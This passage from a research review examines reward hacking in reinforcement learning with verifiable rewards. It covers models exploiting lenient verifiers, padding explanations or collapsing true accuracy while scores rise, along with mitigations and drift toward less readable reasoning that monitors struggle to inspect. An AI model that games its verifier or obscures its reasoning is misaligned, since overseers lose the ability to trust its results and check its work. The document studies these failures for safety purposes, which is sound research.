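The result is much worse if the model cannot improve its honest attempts and can only choose how often to use the shortcut. With a penalty coefficient of 0.04, the optimal policy then uses the shortcut almost every time. Keeping shortcut use below 5% of attempts requires a coefficient of about 0.5. On a problem with no shortcut and a starting pass rate of 20%, that coefficient would limit the optimal policy to a pass rate of 65%, compared with nearly 100% at 0.04.

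Real training also departs from the optimum. Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem and 16.0% when it was the same for all 64. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely.

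The 16.0% figure has a wide margin of error, and the size of the updates matters a great deal. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points when all the problems accepted the same wrong answer. Still, the pattern suggests that a shortcut that works on many problems is more dangerous than an isolated mistake in one answer key. This may help explain why some studies find that training only preserves the starting model's hacking while others find that it amplifies it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, Qwen3-8B's rate of hacking on a separate set of programming tasks rose from 3% to 17% during reinforcement learning.

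A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because the record would be the same if the labels "correct" and "wrong" were swapped among the accepted answers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes reward hacking that arose without prompting in GRPO runs with a KL penalty.

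Another option is to penalize large gradients, on the theory that hacks often sit on narrow peaks of the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this beat its baselines and could replace the KL penalty in some settings. But in a small neural-network test by Moya and colleagues, accepted errors kept growing under gradient regularization.

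### What better verifiers can do

A better verifier provides information about which answers are correct, which a KL penalty lacks. Moya and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that would pass, and wrong answers that would fail. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they also checked a random quarter of the accepted answers in full and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% were correct. A few labels are enough to reveal the one obvious shortcut in this task, but more varied errors might require more checking.

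The type of verifier error matters more than the number of errors. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which reasons mattered, so they knew each explanation's true score. Training on that score raised it from 0.731 to 0.871. When they trained instead on the score from a verifier that checked only whether the stated reasons were sufficient, that score reached 0.940 but the true score fell to 0.667, because the model padded its explanations with irrelevant reasons.

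With a verifier that checked only the final decision, the problem was different: every attempt soon passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal. The damage from the over-generous check recurred in all ten repeat runs, though its size varied. Verifiers whose errors left the ranking of explanations intact did no harm, so developers can test before training how often a verifier scores the worse of two answers higher. Li and colleagues similarly found that two verifier fixes that removed the same number of errors led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

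Stronger learned verifiers reduce reward hacking, but they cost more to run and can still be wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a verifier that agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time with one that agreed 92% of the time. The stronger verifier reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. In the worst case reported in *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy learned to get perfect scores from a trained verifier while its test accuracy fell almost to zero. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it is repairing and removing training environments that encourage bad behavior.

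### Why reasoning may become harder to read

People and monitoring software can look for shortcuts in a model's written reasoning only if that reasoning is readable. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward readability, and GRPO rewards everything in a passing attempt, including any odd phrases. *CLORE* (2026) warns that training may therefore reinforce illegible passages.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the average KL divergence between human writing and the model's output, including both the reasoning and the answer. They prove three results:

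- RLVR puts no upper limit on drift.
- Supervised training does, because the model must keep giving probability to the text in its training data.
- For any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

The proof of the first result constructs a policy that writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then the right answer. The reward depends only on the answer, so no policy scores higher. The proof shows that RLVR allows such a policy, but not that training leads to it.

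Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third result that developers cannot constrain drift without constraining reward, and suggest that keeping reasoning readable will therefore reduce performance. The theorem is correct, but it does not support that suggestion, because its definition of drift also counts improvements in accuracy. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that is never wrong has infinite drift, even if it writes in plain English.

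A modest limit on drift can also leave almost all of the reward achievable. Suppose people answer a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly like them except that it makes fewer mistakes. Its drift is 0.14 if it is wrong 1% of the time and 1.06 if it is wrong once in a million attempts. On problems that people usually get wrong, the model has to reason differently from most people, but a new argument can still be readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they don't know how steep the trade-off is in practice and have not tested the third result.

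Their experiments address a narrower question. They trained three small models on school word problems, either with DAPO or on worked solutions, with five runs of each. To measure readability, they cut the reasoning off at ten points and asked three other models to guess the final answer without seeing the problem. In this table, a negative score means that the reasoning was less readable after RLVR than after supervised training:

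| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Readability | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Readability at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Readability to other runs of the same model | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

Accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the untrained models kept writing after they had answered. Qwen could solve most of the problems before training and showed no drift by this measure. The reasoning of the other two models became less readable, even to copies trained the same way from a different random seed. This would be consistent with random drift among equally rewarded ways of writing, like the drift between equally correct answers.

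The results fit the hypothesis that new tasks cause drift, but three models are too few to establish it, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. Llama solved 8% of problems in one attempt and would probably solve many more in 64, so the task was difficult for it rather than impossible. The RLVR models were also compared with models trained on tidy worked solutions, not with the starting models, so supervised training may have made reasoning clearer rather than RLVR making it more obscure. The examples of drift are mild, such as calling the price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog". Methods also differ between studies, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently.

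Sullivan and Koller also discuss mixed evidence from other work. Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which would limit drift. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing this made the text more readable but reduced performance. Jose (2025) found that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably worsened their results, so some of those passages were useful. Neither finding rules out that a model could learn to reason equally well in plain language.

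A KL penalty may work better against unreadable reasoning than against reward hacking. If unusual wording adds 0.1 to the divergence at each token, it adds 100 over 1,000 tokens. Raising one decisive token from a probability of 0.1% to near certainty adds only 6.9. The penalty therefore mostly discourages widespread changes in wording. However, even a weak KL penalty made pass@128 much worse in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Rewarding readability directly would be more precise, but it would probably require a learned judge, which the policy could learn to exploit.
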